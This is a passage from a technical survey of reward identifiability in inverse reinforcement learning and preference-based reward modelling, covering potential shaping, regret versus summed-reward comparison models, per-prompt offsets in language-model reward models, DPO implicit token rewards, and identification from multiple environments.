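Suppose the analyst assumes a state-action reward and compares complete trajectories. Two rewards that lead to the same comparisons differ by γΦ(s') − Φ(s) on every reachable transition. Since neither reward depends on the next state, this difference can't depend on it either, so Φ must be equal across all states that a given action can lead to from a given state. Φ must also be equal across all starting states.

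For state-only rewards, Φ must be equal across all the states that can follow a given state, whatever the action. These are the linked states of the previous section, so in a reward-decomposable environment only a constant remains undetermined. Unlike with demonstrations, links are enough even when outcomes are random, because people judge individual outcomes instead of averages. In the weather example, comparing two trajectories that visit the same rooms in different weather shows how much the person prefers sun to rain, even though the agent can't influence the weather.

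Starting states have the same effect as links. In the example of the robot arms that alternate moves, demonstrations never showed how left-arm states compare with right-arm states. Comparing runs that start with the left arm to runs that start with the right arm does show this.

In the two rooms, "go" from A can lead to either room, so Φ(A) = Φ(B) in both smaller domains and only a constant remains. If "go" never failed, each action would have only one outcome, and a state-action reward would allow any values for Φ(A) and Φ(B). A state-only reward would still require them to be equal, because either room could still follow A.

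| Reward domain | Numbers in the reward | Free after demonstrations | Free after comparisons | Free after comparisons if "go" never fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| State-action | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| State-only | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This section uses Boltzmann comparisons of complete trajectories that start in A. In the transition row, the last entry is higher than the one before it because two more transitions are impossible when "go" never fails.

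### Checking a remark about restricted domains

The pair of rewards in the second section contradicts a remark by Skalse and colleagues (Appendix E) that Boltzmann policies and Boltzmann comparisons leave the same ambiguity in the smaller domains. The paper has no worked count for a smaller domain, but the two rooms are small enough to count by hand, without the theorems on comparisons.

Suppose two state-action rewards, r and r', give the same Boltzmann comparisons of complete trajectories from A, and let d(s,a) = r'(s,a) − r(s,a). Replacing r with r' must then change the return of every such trajectory by the same amount, D. Four trajectories are enough to determine d.

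| Trajectory from A | Change in return | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A forever | 2·d(A,stay) = D | d(A,stay) = D/2 |
| Try the door once, fail, then stay in A | d(A,go) + d(A,stay) = D | d(A,go) = D/2 |
| Reach B on the first attempt, then stay there | d(A,go) + d(B,stay) = D | d(B,stay) = D/2 |
| Reach B on the first attempt, try the door once, fail, then stay in B | d(A,go) + 0.5·d(B,go) + 0.5·d(B,stay) = D | d(B,go) = D/2 |

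All four differences are equal, so r and r' differ only by a constant, and the comparisons leave one number undetermined. Demonstrations leave two undetermined, so the remark is false for this environment.

The extra information can help distinguish rewards that lead to the same behavior. The third section described a reward under which the agent behaves exactly as it does under the true reward but would much rather start in A. With that reward, staying in A forever has a return of 8.12, and going to B at once and staying there has a return of 8.01. A person with that reward would choose the first trajectory 53 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for a person with the true reward.

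If "go" never fails, the second and fourth trajectories are impossible. Comparisons then leave two numbers free, as demonstrations do, and the remark is correct, provided every run starts in the same room. If some runs start in A and others in B, Φ must be equal in the two rooms, so comparisons leave one number free, even though nothing is random.

### Testing the state-action assumption

Fragments allow a direct test of whether the reward depends on the next state. Show the person two one-step fragments with the same starting state and the same action but different outcomes, such as "go" from B succeeding and "go" from B failing. If the reward depends only on the state and action, both fragments have the same return, and the person should choose each half of the time. Otherwise

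log-odds of choosing success = β · [R(B,go,A) − R(B,go,B)]

Suppose the person's reward is 1.25 for success and 0 for failure, a difference that can't be detected from demonstrations. With β = 1, the person would choose the success 78 percent of the time, which is easy to distinguish from an even split with 100 comparisons.

The fragments must end right after the action. In a longer fragment, the two outcomes may lead to different rooms with different later rewards, so the person could prefer one even if the reward depends only on the state and action. The test also assumes that people judge a fragment by the rewards in it, not by what is likely to happen next.

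### When people judge decisions instead of rewards

Knox and colleagues doubt that people simply add up rewards. In one of their examples, a car is speeding towards a wall but has not yet hit it, while another car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first car has collected more reward so far, but the authors expect most people to prefer the second fragment. They propose that people judge regret, which measures how far each decision falls short of the best one:

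regret(s,a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a)

Here V\* and Q\* are the value function and Q-function of an optimal policy. A fragment's regret is the sum of the regret at each of its steps, and people tend to choose the fragment with less regret.

In the two rooms, V\*(A) = 0.889 and V\*(B) = 2. Staying in A and going from B each have a regret of 0.444, and the two optimal actions have none. A person who compares "go" with "stay" in A therefore chooses "go" with log-odds of 0.444, or a probability of 0.609. The demonstrator goes from A with the same probability, because a Boltzmann-rational agent also chooses actions by how far they fall short of the best one.

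Comparisons based on regret therefore reveal exactly as much about the reward function as Boltzmann-rational demonstrations do. The remark about the smaller domains would be correct if people judged trajectories by regret.

Knox and colleagues nevertheless call the regret model identifiable and the summed-reward model not identifiable in general, because they ask only whether the data determine the set of optimal policies, not the reward itself. An optimal fragment has zero regret and any other has more, so the top-ranked fragments are exactly the optimal ones, and they show which actions are optimal in each state. This works with or without mistakes, with fragments of any fixed length, and in tasks that can end. In the betting example, people who judge by regret prefer taking the bet to playing safe exactly when a win pays more than 10, whether the bet wins or loses.

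If people judge trajectories by regret but an analyst assumes they judge by summed reward, the analyst will mistake regret for reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this problem. In the two rooms, comparisons with an empty fragment would yield a "reward" of −0.444 for staying in A and for going from B, and 0 for the other two actions. This reward leads to the right actions there, but like the logarithm of the policy, it contains no preference between the rooms.

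The test for next-state dependence would not detect the mistake. Two outcomes of the same action have the same regret, so people would choose each outcome half the time even if their reward depended strongly on the outcome.

Another possibility is that people judge outcomes but also consider where a fragment ends. For one step, they would then judge

R(s,a,s') + γV\*(s') − V\*(s)

This change in expected return equals minus the regret when nothing is random, but otherwise also includes good or bad luck. It is the person's reward after shaping with Φ = V\*, so comparisons based on it can reveal redistribution but not shaping. In the two rooms, 4 of 8 numbers stay free for a transition reward and 1 of 4 for a state-action reward. The test now fails in the opposite direction. With the original state-only reward, a person would choose a successful "go" from A over a failed one 64 percent of the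 time, only because B is the better place to end up.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) uses a related model in which people add the value they expect from the last state to the rewards so far. It shows that a person's goals can be inferred even if that expectation is mistaken. Two partial trajectories that end in the same state have the same expected future, so a comparison between them depends only on the rewards along the way. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses this model with a state-only reward.

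### How people actually compare

To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught 50 subjects the rewards in a delivery game on a grid and collected 1,812 preferences between short paths. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the summed-reward model, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the models gave the subjects' answers typical probabilities of about 0.57 and 0.54, so both left most of the variation unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, subjects still tended to prefer the path that improved the vehicle's position more. The game had no randomness, so we can't tell from the data whether subjects were judging the decisions or the expected outcomes.

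Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tried to change how people compare trajectories. In one experiment, they trained subjects to judge trajectories by summed reward and then moved them to a new game. The training worked, but untrained subjects still followed the regret model more closely than trained subjects followed summed reward.

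Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" also shifted answers significantly towards summed reward, although each group had only nine subjects.

When subjects followed the analyst's model more closely, the learned reward was not always better. Rewards learned from subjects who judged summed reward in the game they had trained on led to good behaviour less often than rewards learned from untrained subjects. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problems of summed reward.

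They also ran a small study with random transitions, which can separate decisions from outcomes. They added tunnels that send the vehicle to a random other tunnel, and assigned ten subjects to each of three questions. A question meant to draw attention to outcomes shifted answers significantly towards regret, but a question about better decision-making did not. With so few subjects, it remains unclear whether people judge decisions or outcomes when luck is involved, and hence whether their comparisons reveal how the reward depends on the next state.

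Researchers still use different models of how people compare trajectories. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates human answers using regret, while *SP3O* (2026) reports that most work still assumes summed reward and proposes a model between the two. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both answers based on summed reward and answers based on regret. In a lottery, for example, the first kind reveals that winning is better than losing, while the second reveals that buying the ticket was a mistake.

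## Reward models trained on comparisons of language-model answers

Developers of language models collect comparisons on a large scale by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking them to pick the better one. The developers then train a reward model to predict these choices. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. Developers use that number to train other language models, to pick the best of several answers, or to filter training data.

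Comparisons of language-model answers are comparisons of complete trajectories, so the previous section's results apply. But writing text differs from moving between rooms because each action has only one possible outcome and people rarely compare trajectories with different starting states.

### Text generation as a decision process

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the current state with that token added. An end token finishes the answer, after which there are no more rewards. The discount factor is normally 1.

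A language model chooses tokens at random, but this randomness is part of the policy. The current text s and the chosen token a determine the next text s'. A transition reward R(s,a,s') is therefore the same as a state-action reward on every transition that can happen.

Assuming that the reward depends only on the state doesn't help identify it either. The state is the text so far, which records every earlier choice, like the auxiliary states in the first section. A reward for choosing a token can therefore be written as a reward for the text that ends with that token.

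The main choice is whether the reward model scores whole answers, r(x,y) for prompt x and answer y, or single tokens, r(s,a). *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) scores sentences instead, but its training data are still comparisons of whole answers.

### One free number for every prompt

Most reward models assume that the log-odds of preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ are r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂). This is the Boltzmann comparison with β = 1, which the language-model literature calls the Bradley–Terry model. Now add any function of the prompt to the reward:

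r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)

Adding a function c(x) of the prompt x to the reward raises both answers' rewards by the same amount, so the log-odds stay the same. Conversely, if two rewards give the same log-odds for every pair of answers to x, they differ by the same amount for all those answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Comparisons can therefore identify a reward's equivalence class, but not which reward in that class produced them.

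Each prompt is a starting state, and since people don't compare answers to different prompts, every prompt has its own constant.

This offset is harmless when choosing among answers to one prompt, since it doesn't change their order. It is also harmless for the usual way of training a language model on the reward, which maximises the score minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, π_ref. With a penalty weight of λ, the best policy is

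π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding c(x) multiplies both the exponential and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/λ), which cancels. Rafailov and colleagues warn, however, that training can become unstable if nothing compensates for the offset, because the gradient estimates may vary a great deal.

Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, go further and argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. Correct order is enough to pick the best of several answers. With the penalty, the sizes of the differences between scores also matter, because doubling all scores has the same effect as halving λ.

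Even with a single prompt, the offset can change which answer scores higher if a developer combines several reward models. Suppose one model scores two answers 3 and 0, another scores them 0 and 1, and the developer uses the lower of the two scores for each answer as a precaution. Adding 10 to both of the first model's scores makes the combined scores 0 and 1, which favors the second answer. Adding 10 to the second model's scores instead makes them 3 and 0, which favors the first. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) therefore calls minimums and medians over such models meaningless, and adds a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

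### Comparing scores across prompts

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a history question 3 and 1, and two answers to a coding question 2 and 0. A developer who keeps the best two of the four keeps one answer to each question. If we add 4 to both coding scores, the developer keeps both coding answers and neither history answer, although the model predicts people's choices exactly as well as before. A developer who instead accepts every answer scoring above 2.5 would accept one answer before the change and three after it.

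In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much the offset matters in practice. They used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated four answers to each prompt for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For each of six reward models, they kept the 30 percent of answers with the highest scores. The kept answers had mean ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from every score the mean score of twelve separately generated answers to the same prompt. This left each model's ranking within each prompt unchanged, but it replaced 23 to 50 percent of the kept answers and lowered the mean rating of the selection by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

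The original offsets therefore contained useful information about quality. This is surprising for the three models trained on pairwise preferences, which lost 0.15 to 0.33 points even though their training objective doesn't depend on the offset. The information must come from how the networks generalise. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) suggests two possible reasons. Training sets contain many prompts with few answers each, which may push a network towards one scale for all prompts. Some answers, such as refusals, may also get low scores whatever the prompt is. Neither reason guarantees that another reward model's offsets will be informative.

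Ratings can supply information about a prompt's mean score that comparisons between its answers leave out. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on HelpSteer ratings in three ways. They pulled each prompt's mean score towards its own mean rating, pulled it towards another prompt's mean rating, or set no target for it. Among models with 1.7 billion parameters, those with correct targets selected data rated 0.118 points higher than the data selected by those without targets. The models without targets were slightly better at ranking answers within a prompt, with 76.1 percent of pairs correct against 75.3, so a benchmark that uses only such pairs would favour the model that is worse at selecting data. It is unclear whether better selection leads to a better language model. A preliminary comparison of models fine-tuned on the differently filtered data detected no difference.

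Fixed thresholds also transferred badly between datasets. A threshold that kept 30 percent of the answers in one half of the HelpSteer data kept 26 to 35 percent in the other half, but 46 to 60 percent in the related HelpSteer2 dataset, for five of the six models. The answers in HelpSteer2 come from different sources, so some of the increase may reflect better answers rather than shifted offsets. *InfAlign* (2024) found a similar problem within one dataset. It scored 100 answers to each of ten prompts, and the relation between an answer's score and its rank varied from prompt to prompt.

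*WildReward* (2026) uses signs of satisfaction in real conversations to train a reward model on one global scale. It reports that the model's scores are more comparable across prompts than those of conventional models. But in the HelpSteer test, the answers the model selected had a mean rating of 3.24, no better than those selected by the six other models.

Another option is to ask about single answers. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer a mean quality m and a spread s, and proves that comparisons alone can't determine m and s. Both can be determined by asking whether each answer's quality is above a threshold τ₁ and whether it is above a second threshold τ₂. If quality follows a normal distribution, the shares of "yes" to the two questions give the values of (m − τ₁)/s and (m − τ₂)/s, which can be solved for m and s. For example, if the thresholds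 are 0 and 1 and the shares are 84 and 50 percent, m and s are both 1.

### Rewards for single tokens

Suppose a language model writes two-word instructions for someone in room A, using only the words "go" and "stay". For simplicity, the door always opens, and an answer's score is the number of steps that end in room B. Then "go stay" scores 2, "go go" and "stay go" score 1, and "stay stay" scores 0.

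The three unfinished texts are the prompt alone, the prompt followed by "go", and the prompt followed by "stay". Each allows two next words, so there are 6 token rewards. An answer's score is the sum of its two token rewards. Comparisons between the 4 answers determine 3 independent differences between scores, so 3 degrees of freedom remain in the token rewards, one for each unfinished text.

The previous section showed that only potential shaping changes the returns of all complete trajectories by the same amount, so the three free numbers are the potentials Φ of the three unfinished texts. The discount factor here is 1, and finished texts have a potential of zero. Φ(prompt) is the negative of the prompt's offset, and the other two potentials shift reward between the first word and the second.

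One token reward function that fits gives 1 for each word that moves the reader into B or keeps the reader there. Another gives 0 for the first word and the whole score for the last. Comparisons of complete answers cannot distinguish the two. The same count applies to longer answers. With a ten-word vocabulary and five-word answers, there are 111,110 token reward values, and 11,111 of them can still be chosen freely, again one for each unfinished text.

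### Direct preference optimisation

Solving the formula for the best policy for the reward gives

r(x,y) = λ log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + λ log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when people compare two answers. Rafailov and colleagues used this cancellation to avoid training a separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers adjust the language model until the log-ratios λ log [π/π_ref] predict people's choices. With GPT-4 as the judge, the DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, against 57 percent for a model trained with reinforcement learning.

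The log-ratio is an implicit reward, and every equivalence class contains exactly one reward of this form. It is the one for which

Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/λ) = 1

where the sum runs over all answers y. This is a normalisation. It puts every prompt at the same level, whether the reference model answers it well or badly, so the implicit rewards are a poor guide for comparing answers to different prompts.

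An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the implicit reward splits into one term for each token. In their token-level paper, Rafailov and colleagues widened the definition of equivalent rewards to include potential shaping and showed that

λ log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s)

where V is the value function of the best policy, with the penalty included. DPO therefore selects the token reward whose potential is V. But V depends on the reference model. The table shows the two token rewards described above and those from DPO with λ = 1 and two different reference models. The "even" model writes both words equally often. The "uneven" one does the same, except that after "go" it writes "go" again nine times in ten.

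| Text so far | Next word | Each step in B | Last word only | DPO, even reference | DPO, uneven reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | go | 1 | 0 | 0.380 | 0.233 |
| Prompt | stay | 0 | 0 | −0.620 | −0.305 |
| Prompt, go | stay | 1 | 2 | 0.380 | 0.841 |
| Prompt, go | go | 0 | 1 | −0.620 | −0.159 |
| Prompt, stay | go | 1 | 1 | 0.380 | 0.380 |
| Prompt, stay | stay | 0 | 0 | −0.620 | −0.620 |

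All four columns predict the same choices between answers, but the advantage of starting with "go" over starting with "stay" is 1, 0, 1 and 0.538 respectively. The columns agree only on the difference in value between last words that follow the same text, so after "go", "stay" is worth 1 more than "go" in every column.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) proves a result that explains the DPO columns. Adding up an answer's log-ratios as far as some token gives

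λ log E[exp(r/λ)]

where r is the implicit reward of the finished answer and the average runs over all the ways the reference model might continue. A token's credit is thus the change in the answer's prospects if the reference model writes the rest. The uneven model usually spoils a good start by going straight back to A, so the first "go" earns less and the "stay" after it earns more.

Such token-level credit can still be useful. Rafailov and colleagues took a summary of a post about a job offer and planted two errors in it, a salary of 250,000 instead of 38,000 and a management position instead of an entry-level one. The DPO-trained model's token rewards identified the words containing these errors. This is one illustrative example, and the researchers call for larger studies.

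### Scores for unfinished answers

A reward model trained on whole answers will also output a number for half an answer, but its training doesn't give that number a meaning. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested this by training reward models from seven base models on 90 percent of a public set of about 80,000 comparisons and evaluating them on the rest. The standard reward models identified the preferred answer 84 to 94 percent of the time when given complete answers, but only 48 to 60 percent of the time when given the first half of each. Guessing would give 50 percent.

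Nikulkov then added two terms to the training objective. One pulls the score of each unfinished text towards the final score, and the other towards the score one token later. Together they make the score approximate the expected final score. For the largest model, accuracy on half answers rose from 60.1 to 88.9 percent, while accuracy on complete answers barely changed (93.5 and 93.6 percent).

The extra terms set the potential to the expected final score. In the two-word example, if both words are equally likely, "go" gets 1.5 as a first word, "stay" gets 0.5, and the second word adds or subtracts 0.5. As Nikulkov acknowledges, the expectation depends on who writes the rest, so it doesn't measure the quality of the unfinished text alone.

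These scores can help find mistakes in mathematical reasoning. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate the first wrong step in a solution, a version trained only on whether final answers were correct scored 44.9 on average. The best DPO-style model in the comparison scored 43.2. A much larger model trained on labels for individual steps scored 78.3, so labelling steps seems to help a lot, although the model's size may explain part of the gap.

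The method of turning token rewards into step scores also affects results. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) evaluated the same DPO-style model twice on ProcessBench. The model averaged 23.8 when each step was scored by the sum of all log-ratios up to that point, and 25.4 when only the log-ratios within the step were used.

*Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) defines the value of a reasoning step as the probability of reaching the correct answer, and relies on potential shaping to treat changes in that value as rewards. This works because adding a step to a text has only one possible outcome. If a step could have several outcomes, as when a program calls an outside tool that sometimes fails, the distinction between state-action and transition rewards would matter again.

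### Rewards inferred from a language model's own text

Researchers also apply inverse reinforcement learning to language models, treating the model's text as demonstrations. They can often read the model's exact probabilities, so they know the policy without sampling error. But by the theorem of Cao and colleagues, even an exactly known policy determines the reward only up to one free number for each unfinished text.

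A language model computes a number called a logit for each candidate next token, and each token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that treats logits as Q-values and computes a reward for each token from them without further training, assuming that the model learned from near-optimal writers. But *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) shows that logits match Q-values only up to a term C(s) that depends on the text so far, s. Adding C(s) to every logit after text s leaves all probabilities unchanged but adds C(s) − C(s') to the computed reward, where s' is the text including the new token. This is potential shaping again, so part of the computed reward depends on how training happened to set the overall level of the logits.

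*IR³* (2026) infers what changed when developers tuned a model on human feedback. It mixes one answer from the tuned model with several from the original model and trains a reward to pick out the tuned model's answer. All the answers share a prompt, so Z(x) cancels and, as with human comparisons, the data don't determine the reward's offset for each prompt.

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. For a language model trained to avoid toxic text, this distribution narrowed over successive rounds of evidence. More evidence can reduce uncertainty between rewards that predict different behaviour, but if two rewards predict exactly the same behaviour, their relative probability stays at whatever the analyst assumed at the start.

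## Narrowing the set with more evidence or a convention

When several rewards fit the data equally well, more of the same data will not distinguish between them. An analyst who needs a single reward can look for a different kind of evidence, such as the demonstrator's behaviour in another environment, or adopt a convention, for example that staying put always has a reward of 0. Economists call such a convention a normalisation. It selects one of the rewards that already fit, so it adds no information about the demonstrator.

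### A second environment

Suppose the agent from the two-room example, whose true reward is for being in B, moves to a house where the door sticks more, so that "go" works only half of the time. Because "go" is now less likely to get it to B, the agent chooses "go" in A with probability 0.583 instead of 0.609. A second agent, whose reward is the logarithm of the first agent's policy in the first house, behaves identically in that house. But its reward depends on the action it chooses and not on whether it reaches B, so in the second house it still chooses "go" in A with probability 0.609. Data from the second house can therefore distinguish the two rewards, which no amount of data from the first house could do.

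Cao and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem (their Theorem 2). The observer watches soft-optimal behaviour in two environments with the same states, actions and state-action reward, but with different transition probabilities or discount factors. By the formula for all rewards that fit a policy, the reward equals one expression built from the first policy and another built from the second, so for every state and action

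λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s'|s,a) · v₁(s') = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s'|s,a) · v₂(s')

The observer knows everything here except the value functions v₁ and v₂. With n states and k actions, that makes n·k linear equations in 2n unknowns. Suppose two different pairs of value functions solve them, and let w₁ and w₂ be the differences between the pairs. Subtracting one set of equations from the other removes the policies and leaves

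w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s'|s,a) · w₁(s') = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s'|s,a) · w₂(s')

Constant functions can always satisfy this, because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour. Cao and colleagues call the two environments value-distinguishing if, in every solution, at least one of w₁ and w₂ is constant. The observer then knows one value function up to a constant, and therefore the reward up to a constant.

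In the two houses, "stay" always works, so its equations are 0.5·w₁(A) = 0.5·w₂(A) and 0.5·w₁(B) = 0.5·w₂(B). The two functions are therefore equal, and we can write w for both. The equation for "go" from A becomes

w(A) − 0.5·[0.8·w(B) + 0.2·w(A)] = w(A) − 0.5·[0.5·w(B) + 0.5·w(A)]

which simplifies to 0.3·w(B) = 0.3·w(A). So w is constant, and the two houses determine the reward up to a constant.

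To find the reward itself, write D₁ and D₂ for the value of B minus the value of A in each house. The log-odds of "go" from A are 0.444 in the first house and 0.333 in the second, with the signs reversed in B. Each house gives an expression for how much more "stay" pays in B than in A, and another for how much more "go" pays than "stay" in A:

0.444 + 0.5·D₁ = 0.333 + 0.5·D₂

0.444 − 0.4·D₁ = 0.333 − 0.25·D₂

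The solution is D₁ = 1.111 and D₂ = 1.333. The reward is therefore 1 higher for staying in B than for staying in A, and it is the same for going from A as for staying there. The corresponding equation for B shows that going and staying have the same reward there too. The observer has thus learned, without assuming it, that the reward depends only on the room.

The equations can also have no solution. In these houses, adding the log-odds of "go" in A and B cancels the values, so any state-action reward gives the same sum in both houses. If the agent also gets a bonus of 1 whenever it gets through the door, the bonus averages 0.8 per attempt in the first house and 0.5 in the second, so the sums are 1.6 and 1.0. No state-action reward fits both, so the observer learns that an assumption is wrong. The reward might depend on the next state, or it might differ between the houses.

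### A more patient demonstrator

The second environment can be the same house with a demonstrator who has the same reward but a different discount factor. If the discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.9, an agent that wants to be in B cares more about where it ends up, so it moves from A to B with probability 0.706. An agent with the log-policy reward still makes that move with probability 0.609.

Rolland and colleagues show exactly when this works. With shared dynamics, the equation for w₁ and w₂ rearranges to

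w₁(s) − w₂(s) = Σ P(s'|s,a) · [γ₁w₁(s') − γ₂w₂(s')]

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the right side can't either. If only constant functions have the same expected next-state value under every action, then γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ is some constant c, and so is w₁ − w₂. Since γ₁ and γ₂ differ, both w₁ and w₂ must be constant. This same condition on the dynamics lets a single demonstrator determine a state-only reward. The second discount factor replaces the state-only assumption, so the reward may now depend on the action.

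This requires the observer to know both discount factors. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* takes the discount factor as given, because inferring it from choices requires further assumptions or other information.

### Checking that two environments differ enough

Cao and colleagues' definition is hard to check directly. Rolland and colleagues replace it with an equivalent condition on a matrix that has a row for every state and action and a column for each of the 2n unknown values. Two demonstrators determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2n − 1. For the two houses, it is

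| State and action | v₁(A) | v₁(B) | v₂(A) | v₂(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, stay | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A, go | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| B, go | −0.4 | 0.9 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

One of the four rows is redundant because the two "go" rows have the same sum as the two "stay" rows. The other three are independent, so the rank is 3, as required for two rooms. With three demonstrators, the corresponding rank is 3n − 1.

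Ordinary variation is often enough. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair passed. Two versions of a 100-cell grid with different probabilities of a move going astray also passed. Two discount factors on the same grid were also enough.

Passing the test does not make the reward easy to estimate. In the two houses, solving for D₁ means dividing 0.167, computed from the observed log-odds, by 0.15, the discount factor times the difference between 0.8 and 0.5. An error of 0.01 in the numerator shifts D₁ by about 0.07. If the second door worked 79 percent of the time, the divisor would be 0.005 and the same error would shift D₁ by 2. Cao and colleagues recommend checking the ratio of the largest to the second smallest singular value of the equations, a standard measure of how much the equations amplify errors. The ratio is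 21 for doors that work 80 and 50 percent of the time, and about 770 for doors that work 80 and 79 percent of the time.

Errors in the estimated transition probabilities can also make the rank look higher than it is. Rolland and colleagues show that the true matrix has the required rank if the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds a bound proportional to the error. If the matrix above were an estimate, its second smallest singular value of 0.084 would be large enough to guarantee the required rank as long as the error in each action's transition matrix, measured by its spectral norm, was below 0.084.

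### What the agent cannot influence

In some environments, no number of demonstrators is enough. In the earlier weather example, the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal how much it prefers sun to rain, even if the door, the discount factor or the chance of rain is different. The proof by Rolland and colleagues covers all such changes, including changes to the dynamics of the variable that the agent can't influence.

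They also tested such a case on a grid where a random wind pushes the agent. The remaining ambiguity fell as they added demonstrators with different wind patterns, up to four. Further demonstrators did not reduce it, and the reward never became unique. They conjecture that the limit is related to the number of wind directions.

Assuming a particular form for the reward can resolve ambiguity that remains after observing the demonstrators. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. With 400 states and two demonstrators, the matrix had rank 552, far below the required 799. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, capital after depreciation, and investment), the equations determined all three weights exactly. They also left no free constant, because no weighted sum of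 these quantities is the same in every state. The weights would be wrong, however, if the firm also cared about something not on the list, such as the stability of its workforce.

### Demonstrators who never make mistakes

These results require soft-optimal demonstrators, whose choice frequencies reveal differences in value. With strictly optimal demonstrators, two environments are generally not enough, but many may be. Amin and Singh (2016) showed that suitably chosen environments identify a state-only reward up to a shift and a scale factor.

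An example with three rooms shows why the choice of environments matters. Room A gives a reward of 0, room B gives 1, and room C gives an unknown amount in between. An experimenter lets the agent choose once between staying in C forever and taking a gamble that puts it permanently in B with probability q and permanently in A otherwise. A strictly optimal agent takes the gamble when q is greater than C's reward. Each environment yields only one yes-or-no answer, but the experimenter can vary q across environments to locate C's reward as precisely as desired.

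### Rewards that depend on the next state

A second house determined the state-action reward because expected shaping depends on the dynamics. If Φ differs between the rooms, shaping changes the reward for "go" by different amounts behind the first and second doors, and no single change to a state-action reward can equal both amounts.

Ordinary potential shaping can also change a transition reward without changing the optimal behavior. Its formula contains the discount factor but no transition probabilities, so the same change works in every environment with that discount factor. Data from such environments therefore cannot rule it out, however many environments there are.

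Observing behavior in additional environments with different transition distributions can remove next-state redistribution. In the tray example, adding a better tray let the observer distinguish a charge for each broken glass from a flat charge for each trip. Each tray gives one average charge, so two trays determine both the charge for a trip with a breakage and the charge for a trip without one. If the trip could also end with a chipped glass, the observer would need a third tray. In general, for each state and action, the environments must provide at least as many linearly independent transition distributions as there are possible next states.

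The number of environments can overstate how much evidence they provide. In the grid experiment by Rolland and colleagues, the transition probabilities mix an intended move with a random step to a neighbouring cell. No matter how many mixing proportions are used, they give at most two linearly independent distributions per move, but a move from the middle of the grid has four possible next states. Two proportions were enough to determine a state-action reward, but no number of them would determine a transition reward.

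The table gives the counts for the two rooms, assuming that "stay" always works.

| Soft-optimal demonstrations | Free numbers in a state-action reward (of 4) | Free numbers in a transition reward (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| One house | 2 | 6 |
| Two houses with different doors | 1 | 4 |
| Any number of houses, same discount factor | 1 | 4 |
| Two houses, and a more patient demonstrator in one of them | 1 | 3 |

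In the second and third rows, the four free numbers in the transition reward are the rewards for the two impossible transitions and the two values of Φ. Data from the patient demonstrator restricts Φ to a constant, because a shaping term for one discount factor is generally not a shaping term for another. The rewards for the impossible transitions stay free until the data includes an environment where those transitions are possible.

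### A known end

A single environment can supply enough variation if the task has a known end. Suppose the agent makes a fixed number of decisions, knows how many are left, and gets the same reward for the same state and action throughout. Its policy then changes as the end approaches, because it has fewer future decisions to consider. In the two-room example, with no reward after the last decision, the policy in A is as follows:

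| Decisions left | Log-odds of "go" in A | Probability of "go" in A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.599 |
| 3 | 0.440 | 0.608 |
| No end | 0.444 | 0.609 |

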